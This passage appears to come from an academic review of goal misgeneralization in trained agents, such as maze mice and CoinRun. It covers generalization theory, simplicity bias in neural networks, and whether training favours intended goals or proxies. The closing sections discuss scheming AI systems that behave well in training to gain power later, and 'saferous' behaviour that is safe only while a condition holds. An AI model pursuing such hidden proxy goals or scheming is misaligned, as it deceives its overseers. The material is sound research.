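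MEG also depends on the situations in which researchers measure it. In the training mazes, the mouse must score the same for the goal of reaching the cheese as for the goal of reaching the corner. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals might be the ones that still predict behavior after the environment changes, but they leave this to future work.

One of their experiments shows that the best-fitting goal can differ from the real one even when nothing is hidden. They computed optimal policies for a small grid and made the task easier by enlarging the region that counted as the goal. The score for the actual reward fell, because doing well on an easy task is weak evidence of trying to do well. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the policies always headed for the nearest squares of the region and so looked strongly directed at those squares alone.

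Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. For example, a mouse going after a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not settle for cheese it could only eat tomorrow. They say that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system, although they accept that it can be useful. The objection seems less serious for prediction, because two versions of a goal either lead to different behavior in some situation, which researchers can then test, or never do, in which case a forecaster can use whichever is more convenient.

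### More than one proxy in a network

The CoinRun agent may not have a single goal, though we have assumed so far that it does. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. In Langosco and colleagues' networks, both use the same image-processing layers. The researchers collected the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

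The agent kept running through the permeable wall, which someone who took these estimates to be its goal would not have expected. When walls are solid, "move right" and "move to the wall" predict the same behavior, and only an unusual test distinguished them. No training level continued past the wall, so neither the actor nor the critic had learned anything about what was there, and they extrapolated differently. A theory could therefore correctly predict what a network learns to value and still be wrong about what the network does.

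In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During its training, the cheese could be anywhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. They tested the network in 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the route to it diverged from the route to the top-right corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so "it goes to the corner" would have been a poor prediction.

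They then tried to predict the choice from the distance between the cheese and the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The predictions were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". The straight-line distance from the fork mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, although an ideal mouse would care only about steps. Cheese that looks close seems to attract the network, even when walls make the route long.

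Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. One could also say that it has a single goal, in which cheese outweighs the corner only when it is nearby. Formal tests for agency can give different results depending on whether they allow an agent to have more than one goal. Orseau and colleagues moved an object towards one balloon and then had it turn towards another. Its path had a −log p of about 92 for an agent with a fixed goal, 64 for a device and 30 for an agent that may switch goals, where a lower value means a better fit. The object therefore looks like a device if the test includes only agents with fixed goals, and like an agent if it also includes agents that may switch.

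Researchers have also looked for goals inside the network. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks on one of two tasks and found that a separate classifier could not identify from the weights which task a network had learned. They take this as evidence that networks do not encode goals directly, but concede that the classifier may be at fault. Mini and colleagues had more success with activations, the numbers a network computes for a particular input. About halfway through the maze network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing these channels' activations with ones from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the other maze had its cheese in the same place. Raising just one of 32,768 activations often sent the mouse to a different part of the maze.

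It is less clear that these channels represent a goal. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the change in activations caused by the cheese, the mouse often acted as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the same change did not make it seek the cheese more. These results are better explained by a network that records the cheese's location than by one with an adjustable desire for cheese. Editing all 11 channels also steered the mouse less effectively than moving the cheese did, so other parts of the network must carry some of the same information.

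### Could we do without goals?

Perhaps predicting behavior is enough. Rajcic and Søgaard propose running AI systems in realistic simulations and observing what they do, without assuming any goals. If we knew what a network would do in every situation that matters, we would learn nothing more from knowing its goal. A designer deciding whether to release the mouse wouldn't need to know whether it wants the corner or wants cheese and is wrong about where the cheese is. Armstrong and Mindermann's results are also less worrying if we only want to predict behavior. They consider an AI system that infers what people want in order to help them, which would be disastrous if it mistook a preference for its opposite. That mistake wouldn't affect a forecast, because the two descriptions predict the same actions.

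Nobody can list every situation that matters, and this is the main argument for talking about goals. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge a version of this problem when they say that a simulation would have to anticipate how people will use AI systems. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward function is usually much shorter than the policy it leads to, and that people often prefer to learn the reward function when an agent must work in new environments. Mini and colleagues give the same reason for studying goals. If "go to the corner" correctly describes the mouse's goal, it predicts the mouse's path in millions of mazes that no one has drawn yet.

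But a short description is only useful if it stays accurate, and results so far are mixed. "Move right" still described the CoinRun agent after the wall became permeable, but "prefers yellow" failed for many of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents once the line was green. To find out whether a goal compresses a network's behavior, we therefore need to test each network separately, fitting the description to some unfamiliar situations and checking it on others. Brown and Young did something close to this when they fitted their model to agents trained on one goal and used it to predict the behavior of agents trained on two. Their model assigns values to colors and shapes, so it is shorter than a full list of actions but more detailed than a single goal.

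A theory of generalization could aim for a description of about that size. Predicting which features of a situation a network's actions will depend on may be more realistic than calculating what a network with millions of parameters will do on every input, which is hopeless for now. For the mouse, it would be enough to know how much its route will depend on where the cheese is, whether or not we call that dependence a goal.

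## Why do guarantees about test error stop at the training distribution?

A theory of learned goals would have to describe how the mouse's route depends on the cheese in mazes that never appeared in training. The best-established theorems about generalization instead limit how far a network's error on its training examples can be from its error on new examples from the same distribution. Many of them hold for any training distribution, but a short proof shows that we can't use them to determine whether the mouse learned to go to the cheese or to the corner.

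### What the classical theory proves

Let D be the training distribution, which gives a probability to every pair of an input x and a correct output y, and let S be a sample of m independent pairs from D. The training error L_S(h) of a function h is the share of pairs in S that it gets wrong. Its risk L_D(h) is the probability that it gets a new pair from D wrong. We want to know the risk, but we can calculate only the training error.

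For a single function chosen in advance, the two are probably close if m is large. But training picks a function after seeing the sample, and some functions fit the sample by luck. The more candidates there are, the likelier it is that at least one of them got lucky. Uniform convergence deals with this by limiting the gap for all candidates at once. If training chooses from a class H of N functions, then with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

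|L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ √( ln(2N/δ) / (2m) ).

Here δ is the risk we accept of drawing an unrepresentative sample. With a million candidate functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 3 percentage points, whichever one training selects.

Neural networks can compute far too many functions for this formula to be useful, so theorists replace the count of functions with a measure of how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. For yes-or-no outputs, the usual measure is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The gap is then at most about √(d/m) (Isola 2024, *NN Generalization*). A class with few parameters can still be very flexible. For example, the curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, and an infinite VC dimension (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn 2026, *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*).

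PAC-Bayes bounds don't treat all candidates alike. Before seeing the sample, the theorist chooses a prior π, a probability distribution over functions. Training then returns another distribution ρ, such as the trained network with a little random noise in its parameters. For a standard version of the bound, with probability at least 1 − δ every ρ satisfies

L_D(ρ) ≤ L_S(ρ) + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ).

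L_D(ρ) and L_S(ρ) are the average risk and average training error of functions picked at random from ρ, and m and δ are as before. KL(ρ‖π) is the average of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) over functions h picked from ρ, and it measures how far training has moved from the prior. If training returns a single function h, the KL term is ln(1/π(h)), so the guarantee is tighter for functions the prior made more probable. Suppose the prior gives a function with a k-bit description a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. A network that compresses to 10,000 bits and was trained on a million examples then has risk at most 6 percentage points above its training error (for δ = 0.05).

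### Networks that can fit noise

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues challenged the classical account with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones, which left no pattern to learn. Standard networks fitted the random labels perfectly, with no change to the training settings, but were wrong on 90% of new photographs, the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same networks do well on new photographs.

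A uniform convergence guarantee depends only on the class of functions and the number of examples, and it has to hold for every distribution. Because the gap between training and test error is 90 points with random labels, any such guarantee must also allow a 90-point gap with the true labels, where the actual gap is small. Counting only the functions that gradient descent can reach does not solve this, because gradient descent found the functions that fit the random labels. The usual methods for keeping networks simple do not explain the small gap with true labels either. When Zhang and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on the true labels fell only slightly.

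The usual answer today is that the class is huge, but training tends to find some of the functions that fit rather than others. In linear models with more parameters than examples, gradient descent that starts from zero provably converges to the fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared parameters. A similar tendency may account for double descent, in which test error falls as a model grows, rises until the model can just fit the data, and then falls again, since a larger class can contain smoother functions that fit. Isola describes the result as a simple function with narrow spikes that pass through the noisy examples and add little error elsewhere.

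PAC-Bayes bounds can use a prior that favors simple functions, and some of them give informative guarantees for real networks. Researchers understand test error much better than they did in 2016, at least for new examples from the training distribution.

### Two functions with the same risk

Suppose that two functions f and g give the same output on every input in some set A, and that D gives A a probability of 1. Let ℓ(h(x), y) be the loss of h on one example, and let 1_A(x) be 1 if x is in A and 0 otherwise. Then

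L_D(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · 1_A(x)] = E[ℓ(g(x), y) · 1_A(x)] = L_D(g),

where E is the average over D. Inputs outside A contribute nothing to either average, and inside A the two functions are the same. No bound on this risk can rank f above g, however much data there is, because the risks are equal.

Suppose a mouse is trained in mazes where the cheese is always in the corner. It could learn to go to the cheese (a cheese-seeker) or to go to the corner (a corner-seeker). Count each maze as one example, and let the loss be the share of the available return that the mouse misses. Both policies have the same loss on these mazes, so any theorem that bounds the cheese-seeker's loss on new mazes from the training distribution also bounds the corner-seeker's loss by the same amount. This is true even of PAC-Bayes bounds, which depend on a prior. A prior might give the corner-seeker a thousand times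 as much probability, and so a tighter bound, but that bound also holds for the cheese-seeker because their expected losses are equal.

As with training reward, a few exceptions add little to the difference between the risks of f and g, which is at most the probability that the two disagree. If one maze in 10,000 has its cheese elsewhere, a test set of 10,000 mazes has a 37% chance of containing no such maze.

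Choosing a smaller class of functions doesn't help either. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that reversing the answers of every function in a class of yes-or-no functions on some fixed set of inputs leaves the VC dimension unchanged. If "yes" means turning towards the corner at a fork, we could reverse what every function in the class does in the unfamiliar mazes without affecting the guarantee.

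### When the test distribution is different

There are theorems for networks that train on one distribution and work on another. A typical case is a spam filter that learns from many people's email and then has to sort a new user's. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the training distribution the source and the new one the target. For every yes-or-no function h in a class H, they prove that

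ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h on the source and the target. The divergence ½d is the largest difference, over all pairs of functions in H, between how often the two disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. The joint error λ is the smallest value of ε_S(h\*) + ε_T(h\*) that any single function h\* in H achieves.

The bound follows from three inequalities. The target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree on the target. That rate is at most ½d more than the rate at which they disagree on the source. The disagreement rate on the source is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*).

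We can apply it to the mouse by reducing each maze to one fork, where one branch leads to the corner and the other doesn't. The cheese is always down the corner branch in the source mazes and down the other branch in the target mazes. The table gives the bound for two kinds of network that make no errors on the source mazes.

| What the network can detect | Source error | Divergence ½d | Joint error λ | Bound on target error |
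|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls and cheese | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Walls only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

If a network can detect the cheese, it could learn to seek the cheese, which is right in every maze, so λ is 0. It could also learn to seek the corner. These two functions agree on every source maze and disagree on every target maze, so the divergence term ½d is 1. If the network can't detect the cheese, source and target mazes look the same to it and the divergence is 0. But every turn that is right in one is then wrong in the other, so any function's source and target error rates add up to 1, and λ is 1. In both cases the theorem's upper bound on target error is at least 1, so it doesn't limit how often the mouse goes wrong.

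A better measure of divergence wouldn't solve the problem. The only information about h that the bound uses is its source error, which is zero for both the cheese-seeker and the corner-seeker. The bound must therefore be loose enough to hold for the corner-seeker, which is always wrong on the target. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to replace λ with the error that one distribution's labeling rule makes on the other, but this version still has a divergence term and the same problem.

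Ben-David and colleagues say that source data alone is not enough when λ is large. Estimating λ usually takes some labeled examples from the target, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020). For the mouse, that would mean collecting mazes with the cheese somewhere else, and someone who had those mazes could watch where the mouse goes instead of estimating λ. The bound is more useful for spam, since people mostly agree on what spam is and a new user's email is fairly similar to everyone else's.

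### No free lunch

The earlier count of yes-or-no functions is a special case of the no-free-lunch theorem. Ebtekar and colleagues give a version with n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m inputs already seen. In that version, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data, and at any unseen input, equal numbers of them give each of the k outputs.

In their example, inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, because f(x) = x fits. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, if we take the remainder after dividing by 19, and it sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit all three examples, and they are split equally among the 19 possible outputs for 0. The function f(x) = x belongs to a small family, the 361 functions of the form ax + b, but the cubic belongs to an equally small one, the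 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b.

Past experience alone doesn't justify a preference, because the same counting argument applies if we treat each problem we have solved as an example and the next problem as the unseen input. Ebtekar and colleagues also apply this argument to AI safety. They call a response "saferous" if it is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition held throughout training, a developer who trained a system on safe responses also trained it on saferous ones.

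None of this rules out a theory of learned goals. The theorem counts all the fitting functions equally, but a particular training method may favor some over others. Whether gradient descent on a given network favors x or its rival can have a definite answer, even though no method is best for every problem. The minimum-norm theorem gives such an answer for linear models. It identifies one of infinitely many fitting solutions, which determines the model's output on every input, including inputs far from the training data.

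### Explaining a bias and describing it

Researchers disagree about whether showing that networks prefer simple functions would explain why deep learning works. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the explanation would be incomplete. The classical theorems connect a simple class of functions to a small generalization gap, without assuming that the world is simple. The newer accounts concern individual functions with a low norm or a short description, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects those properties to good predictions. They think the name "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle.

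PAC-Bayes bounds are an obvious counterexample, since they can be tighter for an individual function if it is compressible. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the data. This seems right. Facts about particular kinds of data, such as the statistics of photographs, could justify the assumption, but each domain would then need its own explanation.

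Ebtekar and colleagues think a general answer exists. It builds on Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that averages the predictions of all computer programs, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Program length depends on the programming language, so they let the programs consult all the information the predictor can access, which would include any language in use. They prove that a rival can do much better only if its code contains information about the data that wasn't already accessible. The rival's total loss, measured by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, can be lower by at most about the amount of that extra information. They also cite preliminary evidence that modern networks roughly approximate this ideal.

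Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that no program can learn to predict every computable sequence, because one can always construct a sequence whose next bit is the one the program considers less likely. Solomonoff induction avoids this limit only because no computer can carry it out. Any actual prediction program approximates it for some choice of programming language, so saying that a neural network does so means little. Sterkenburg writes that identifying a network's bias "can only be a starting point", after which one has to ask what kinds of data the bias suits. Ebtekar and colleagues accept part of this argument, agreeing that "simplicity" could stand for any preference until someone fixes a language. They claim that no accessible rival will be much better than the ideal predictor, but not that the ideal predictor will be right.

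An accurate description of the bias would be enough to predict goals. If we knew that training favors corners over cheese, we could predict where the mouse will go even if we had no reason to think that favoring corners is wise. The choice of language still matters, though, because "the mouse will learn the simplest goal that fits" is not a prediction until someone says how to measure simplicity. The measure has to suit the network, which may receive yellow as two signals rather than one color.

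## Do neural networks prefer simple functions, and simple in what sense?

Researchers can look for a network's bias without training it. They set the parameters at random, record the resulting function, and repeat this many times. If some functions come up far more often than others, the network is biased toward them before it has seen any data.

### From parameters to functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes with them. Many settings can give the same function, and some functions have many more settings than others. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) argues that this map is the main source of networks' preference for simple functions.

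Even in a single artificial neuron, the simplest functions can have the most parameter settings. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It outputs yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and no otherwise, and each of w₁, w₂ and b can be −1, 0 or 1. Of the 27 possible settings, 12 give a neuron that always outputs no and 4 give one that always outputs yes. Of the 14 other possible functions, 11 have one setting each and three, including "yes if exactly one input is 1", have none. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020) did the same kind of count over all 16.8 million settings of a neuron with seven inputs in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*.

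Larger networks have too many settings to list, so researchers take samples. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two layers of 40 ReLUs, neurons that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. In a sample of ten billion random settings, some functions came up again and again. If all functions were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7r), which is about 1% for the most common one. If this pattern holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, although a sample of ten billion can show only about ten of them.

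The researchers wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and calculated its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when the string consists of repeated patterns. Every function with a high probability had low complexity. The researchers got similar results when they instead measured the length of the shortest logical formula for each function, or how easily its output changes when its inputs change.

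### An upper bound on probability

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

P(f) is the prior probability of f, the chance that random parameters produce it. K̃(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs all of f's answers. No program can calculate this length exactly for every f. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f.

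The bound limits how common a complex function can be, because any common function must have a short description. At most 1,000 functions can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. Anyone who knows the network could list these functions and identify each one with a 10-bit number. Describing one of them therefore takes at most about 10 bits, plus whatever it takes to describe the network.

A function can have a short description and still be rare, so this argument doesn't work in reverse. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't prove that networks are biased. Even a network that computed every function with equal probability would satisfy it. Another result is that most random draws land fairly close to the bound, but it concerns typical draws, not any particular function. If the bound limits one goal to a probability of one in a million and another to one in a billion,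 the second could still be more likely.

### Changing the strength of the bias

It is hard to show that this bias makes networks generalize well if every network has it, so in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to weaken it. They replaced the ReLUs with tanh neurons, whose output levels off at −1 and 1, and drew the initial weights from wider and wider bell curves. Large weights push a deep tanh network into a chaotic regime, where similar inputs can lead to very different outputs.

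Even with initial weights eight times as large as usual, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But there are very few simple functions, since the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. With the smaller weights, the probability of each function fell with complexity at a rate that almost exactly cancelled this growth, so all levels of complexity came up about equally often. With the larger weights, it fell too slowly to cancel the growth, and nearly every random draw gave a complex function.

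The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks with large initial weights made many more errors when the correct function was simple. When it was very complex, both kinds did badly. Larger initial weights also led to more errors on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. But in networks with ReLUs, the size of the initial weights made almost no difference to the bias toward simple functions.

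Using other types of neuron can reverse the bias toward simple functions. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites networks whose specialized neurons favor complex functions. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each architecture favors functions of a particular level of complexity, which researchers can find by examining networks with random weights. On this view, the preference for simple functions is a property of the architectures people happen to use.

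Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the functions learned by trained networks would be. They measured how often untrained networks produced functions of each complexity, and multiplied this by the chance that such functions would fit the training data. The result matched the main trends in the complexity of the learned functions, for both sizes of initial weights. This is close to the kind of prediction we would want for goals, but it used the correct answers on all 128 inputs and predicted only complexity.

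### Does gradient descent follow the same odds?

Imagine training a network by drawing random parameters until a setting happens to fit the data. The result would be a sample from what statisticians call the Bayesian posterior. For two functions f and g that both fit the training data S perfectly,

P(f | S) / P(g | S) = P(f) / P(g),

because the data rule out other functions but don't change the odds between these two. If real training behaved this way, the odds of a corner-seeking mouse over a cheese-seeking one would be fixed before training began.

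Real training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small batches of examples. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether SGD finds each function about as often as random sampling would. In their main experiment, they trained a network on 10,000 images to tell odd digits from even ones, and repeated this a million times from different starting points. They identified each learned function by its answers on 100 test images, which allows about 1.3 × 10³⁰ functions that fit the training data, and counted how often each one appeared. Random sampling would have taken far too long, so they estimated each function's probability under random sampling with a Gaussian process, an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

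The two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the total probability under both methods. Results were broadly similar with other optimizers and architectures, and on pictures of clothing and movie reviews.

The agreement is impressive, though perhaps less so than it seems given that there are 10³⁰ possible functions. Mingard and colleagues found that each test image had its own error rate and that errors on different images were roughly independent. The probability of a function is then roughly the product of 100 probabilities, one for each test image, and most of these must be close to 1, since the networks got fewer than 2% of test images wrong. Any two methods that tend to get the same images wrong would agree on which functions are most common.

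When Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels, the agreement between random sampling and gradient descent largely disappeared. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the probability under random sampling, but only 24.3% under gradient descent. They think this is because noisy labels weaken the bias, so that no small group of functions dominates.

Later experiments gave conflicting results about whether random sampling generalizes as well as gradient descent. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the experiment favoring gradient descent had used at most 32 training examples, while one favoring random sampling had used far more. They tested sizes in between, using networks whose weights were all +1 or −1. With 30 handwritten digits, a typical network that fitted the training data classified 28.5% of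 test images correctly, compared with 58.7% for one trained by gradient descent. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap generally narrowed as the data grew, but at 600 images gradient descent was still at least 5 percentage points ahead in every case.

It isn't obvious where goal misgeneralization falls in this range. A mouse may train in 100,000 mazes and still have no data on what to do when the cheese isn't in the corner. Pakman and colleagues' results suggest that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce.

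### Different kinds of simplicity

So far, "simple" has mostly meant that a function has a short description, but the literature also uses the word in other ways. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites evidence that networks first learn low-frequency functions, whose output changes slowly as the input changes. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes small networks that use only a few combinations of their inputs. It also reports that transformers, the architecture behind large language models, usually learn interactions among few inputs before those among many. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) approximates a network with a polynomial and counts the network as simple if the polynomial's degree is low. Singular learning theory has its own measure,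 the local learning coefficient.

These measures can disagree about how simple a function is. The table compares two functions of seven inputs. One copies the first input, and the other, parity, outputs yes if an odd number of the inputs are 1.

| Measure | Copy the first input | Parity of all seven inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | Short | Short |
| Frequency | Low: changing the other six inputs has no effect | As high as possible: changing any input reverses the output |
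| Inputs used | 1 | 7 |
| Polynomial degree | 1 | 7 |
| Ease of learning | Easy | Often hard for gradient descent |

Parity takes one line of code but is as complex as possible by three of the other measures. How hard it is to learn also depends on the data. *Sometimes less is more* cites a proof that training small ReLU networks on parities fails, with guarantees that grow exponentially in the number of inputs involved. It also cites a proof that training succeeds when some inputs are more common than others.

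A useful measure of simplicity has to be something we can calculate before training the network whose behavior we want to predict. Defining simple functions as the ones that networks learn first would avoid the disagreement, but it would also make "networks learn simple functions first" true by definition, so the claim would predict nothing.

### Equally predictive cues

In the experiments closest to the mouse's situation, a network gets several cues that all predict the right answer. For *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built datasets where one cue was simpler than the rest (this Shah is not the one from the goal misgeneralization experiments). They counted a cue as simpler if a network using only that cue needs fewer straight pieces to form the boundary between the two classes.

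Networks relied entirely on the simplest cue, even when 249 complex ones predicted the label equally well. In another test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. The trained networks used only the digit, and randomly replacing the photographs had no effect on their answers. A network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% right, so the photographs weren't too hard to learn from.

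The bias toward simple cues sometimes persisted even when it reduced accuracy. When the simple cue allowed only 95% accuracy and each complex cue allowed 100%, networks still used only the simple cue and got about 5% of test examples wrong. When the simple cue was removed, the same networks learned the complex cues perfectly from the same number of examples.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained networks on pictures of shapes in which color, size, shape and orientation each gave the right answer, then tested them on pictures where the cues conflicted. Networks of three architectures, each trained ten times, nearly always went by color. For two of the architectures, accuracy on the other cues was no better than chance.

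To explain this order, Scimeca and colleagues trained networks of various sizes on each cue separately and recorded the smallest one that could memorize the labels. Color needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. This matches the order in which networks preferred the cues, and someone could use the measure in advance.

But the evidence is thin. A random ranking of four cues would match the observed one in 1 of 24 cases. Scimeca and colleagues also measured how far they could move a trained network's parameters before retraining led it to a different cue, and by this measure shape ranked ahead of size. Networks don't always favor color, either. Brown and Young's maze agents generally relied more on shape. Predicting the difference between their crosses and diamonds would be a good test of the method.

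Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers have no general definition of a feature, so they demonstrate the bias on partly artificial data where they have chosen the features themselves. Researchers studying an agent in a maze have no such predefined list of cues.

More data can change which features a network uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares learning to compressing the training labels. An ideal compressor chooses the rule that minimizes the length of the rule plus the length of a list correcting its errors. If a simple rule is right 95% of the time, the corrections take about 0.29 bits per example. A perfect rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe therefore gives a shorter total after about 3,500 examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks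 switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor would.

If two rules both fit every example, neither needs corrections, and the shorter one is preferred however much data there is. If the shorter rule has rare exceptions, the number of exceptions needed to make the longer, more accurate rule preferable depends on how much longer it is. This might explain why some agents stopped following a proxy after training on a few levels that contradicted it, while others needed many more, but testing this would require measuring the lengths of the two rules.

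### From seven inputs to large networks

We know most about the bias toward simple functions in cases where researchers can observe whole functions and measure them directly. For a single neuron, they can count every setting. For a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, they can list a function's 128 answers and calculate its complexity. They can also estimate its probability from a sample, unless the function is too rare to appear in one.

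For image classifiers, researchers have to define a function by its answers on a small set of images. Mingard and colleagues couldn't repeat their full calculation for MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the systems were too big. They argue that the same principles apply because these systems strongly resemble their small networks, which is plausible but still an extrapolation. They also expect that much of the success of models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer adds to the initial preference for simplicity. Developers fine-tune a language model from parameters that earlier training has shaped, so the odds for random parameters may be a poor guide to what it will learn next.

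Researchers could get closer to the question of goals without using a large network. Mingard and colleagues took their 100 test images from the same collections as their training images, but the method doesn't require this. Researchers could instead use 100 mazes in which the cheese and the corner are in different directions, with the turn at one fork as the yes-or-no answer. "Always turn towards the corner" and "always turn towards the cheese" would then be two of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions. Random sampling would estimate the probability of each, or at least of the mixtures of the two that are common enough to measure. Training the network many times would show whether gradient descent finds these functions with similar probabilities outside the training distribution.

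## Does a preference for simplicity favour the intended goal or a proxy?

Even if training favors simple functions, we still need to know whether "go to the corner" is simpler than "go to the cheese" to predict where the mouse will go. AI safety researchers have debated the general version of this question for years, mostly without experiments, and have drawn opposite conclusions from simplicity.

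### Why a proxy might be simpler

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) considers trained networks that plan toward goals of their own. Many proxies fit the training data, so at least one probably has a shorter description than the single intended goal. The paper's example is human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but left them caring about food, company and pain. Early humans couldn't observe DNA, so a brain that aimed to spread its genes would have needed a built-in model of genetics. A brain can detect pain directly, which makes "avoid pain" much shorter to specify. Pursuing a proxy also takes less thinking. A child who cared only about reproducing would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later.

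The argument from numbers is not very strong, because it depends on the lengths of goals being unrelated to what the designers want. If they were unrelated and N goals fit the data, the intended goal would be the shortest only one time in N. But designers often want things that are easy to describe, at least for people. The evolution example also depends on a condition the paper mentions, that the intended goal is especially hard to specify when the system's inputs contain little information about it. Early humans met that condition because they had no information about DNA, but a mouse can see the cheese, and a language model has read a great deal about what people want.

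### Competence and correction

Some researchers argue that competence carries over to new situations better than goals do, because a system gets evidence from the world when its beliefs are wrong but not when its values are. Suppose an AI system has picked up a false rule that logarithms usually start with 2. It uses the rule to design a bridge, the simulated bridge collapses, and the system looks for the error. If it has learned to value flattering people as well as helping them, no such failure will reveal the problem. The system may notice that it likes to flatter, but it will judge this by the values it already has. Competence is also useful for almost any task, so even a badly designed training environment teaches some of it. In contrast, a system can learn to share people's goals only from feedback about what they want.

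*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. One of its footnotes gives another reason to expect competence and goals to differ. A preference for simple theories may work well because many real patterns are simple, but Carlsmith points out that the world contains no "true goal" for a simple goal to match.

The argument about correction applies best to systems that keep finding and fixing their own mistakes. The mouse doesn't do this, because its parameters are fixed by the time someone moves the cheese. Training varied the walls but not the cheese's position, so the mouse can find its way through new mazes but misses the cheese. For more capable systems, the argument explains why a wrong goal would last, but not why training would produce one.

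### Pointing to an intention

A model that already understands what its designers want may need very few extra parameters to pursue it. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi is probably harder to learn, but once a model has both concepts, aiming at wabi-sabi may take no more parameters than aiming at pleasure. Even if a model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, it could label each one with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, switching from a goal with a label of average length to the simplest possible goal would save at most 50 parameters, in a model that might have a trillion.

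Whether a 50-bit difference is small depends on why simplicity matters. If simple goals help only by freeing up parameters for other uses, the saving is negligible. But if training selects each goal with a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, where k is its length in bits, a goal that is 50 bits shorter is about a quadrillion times as likely.

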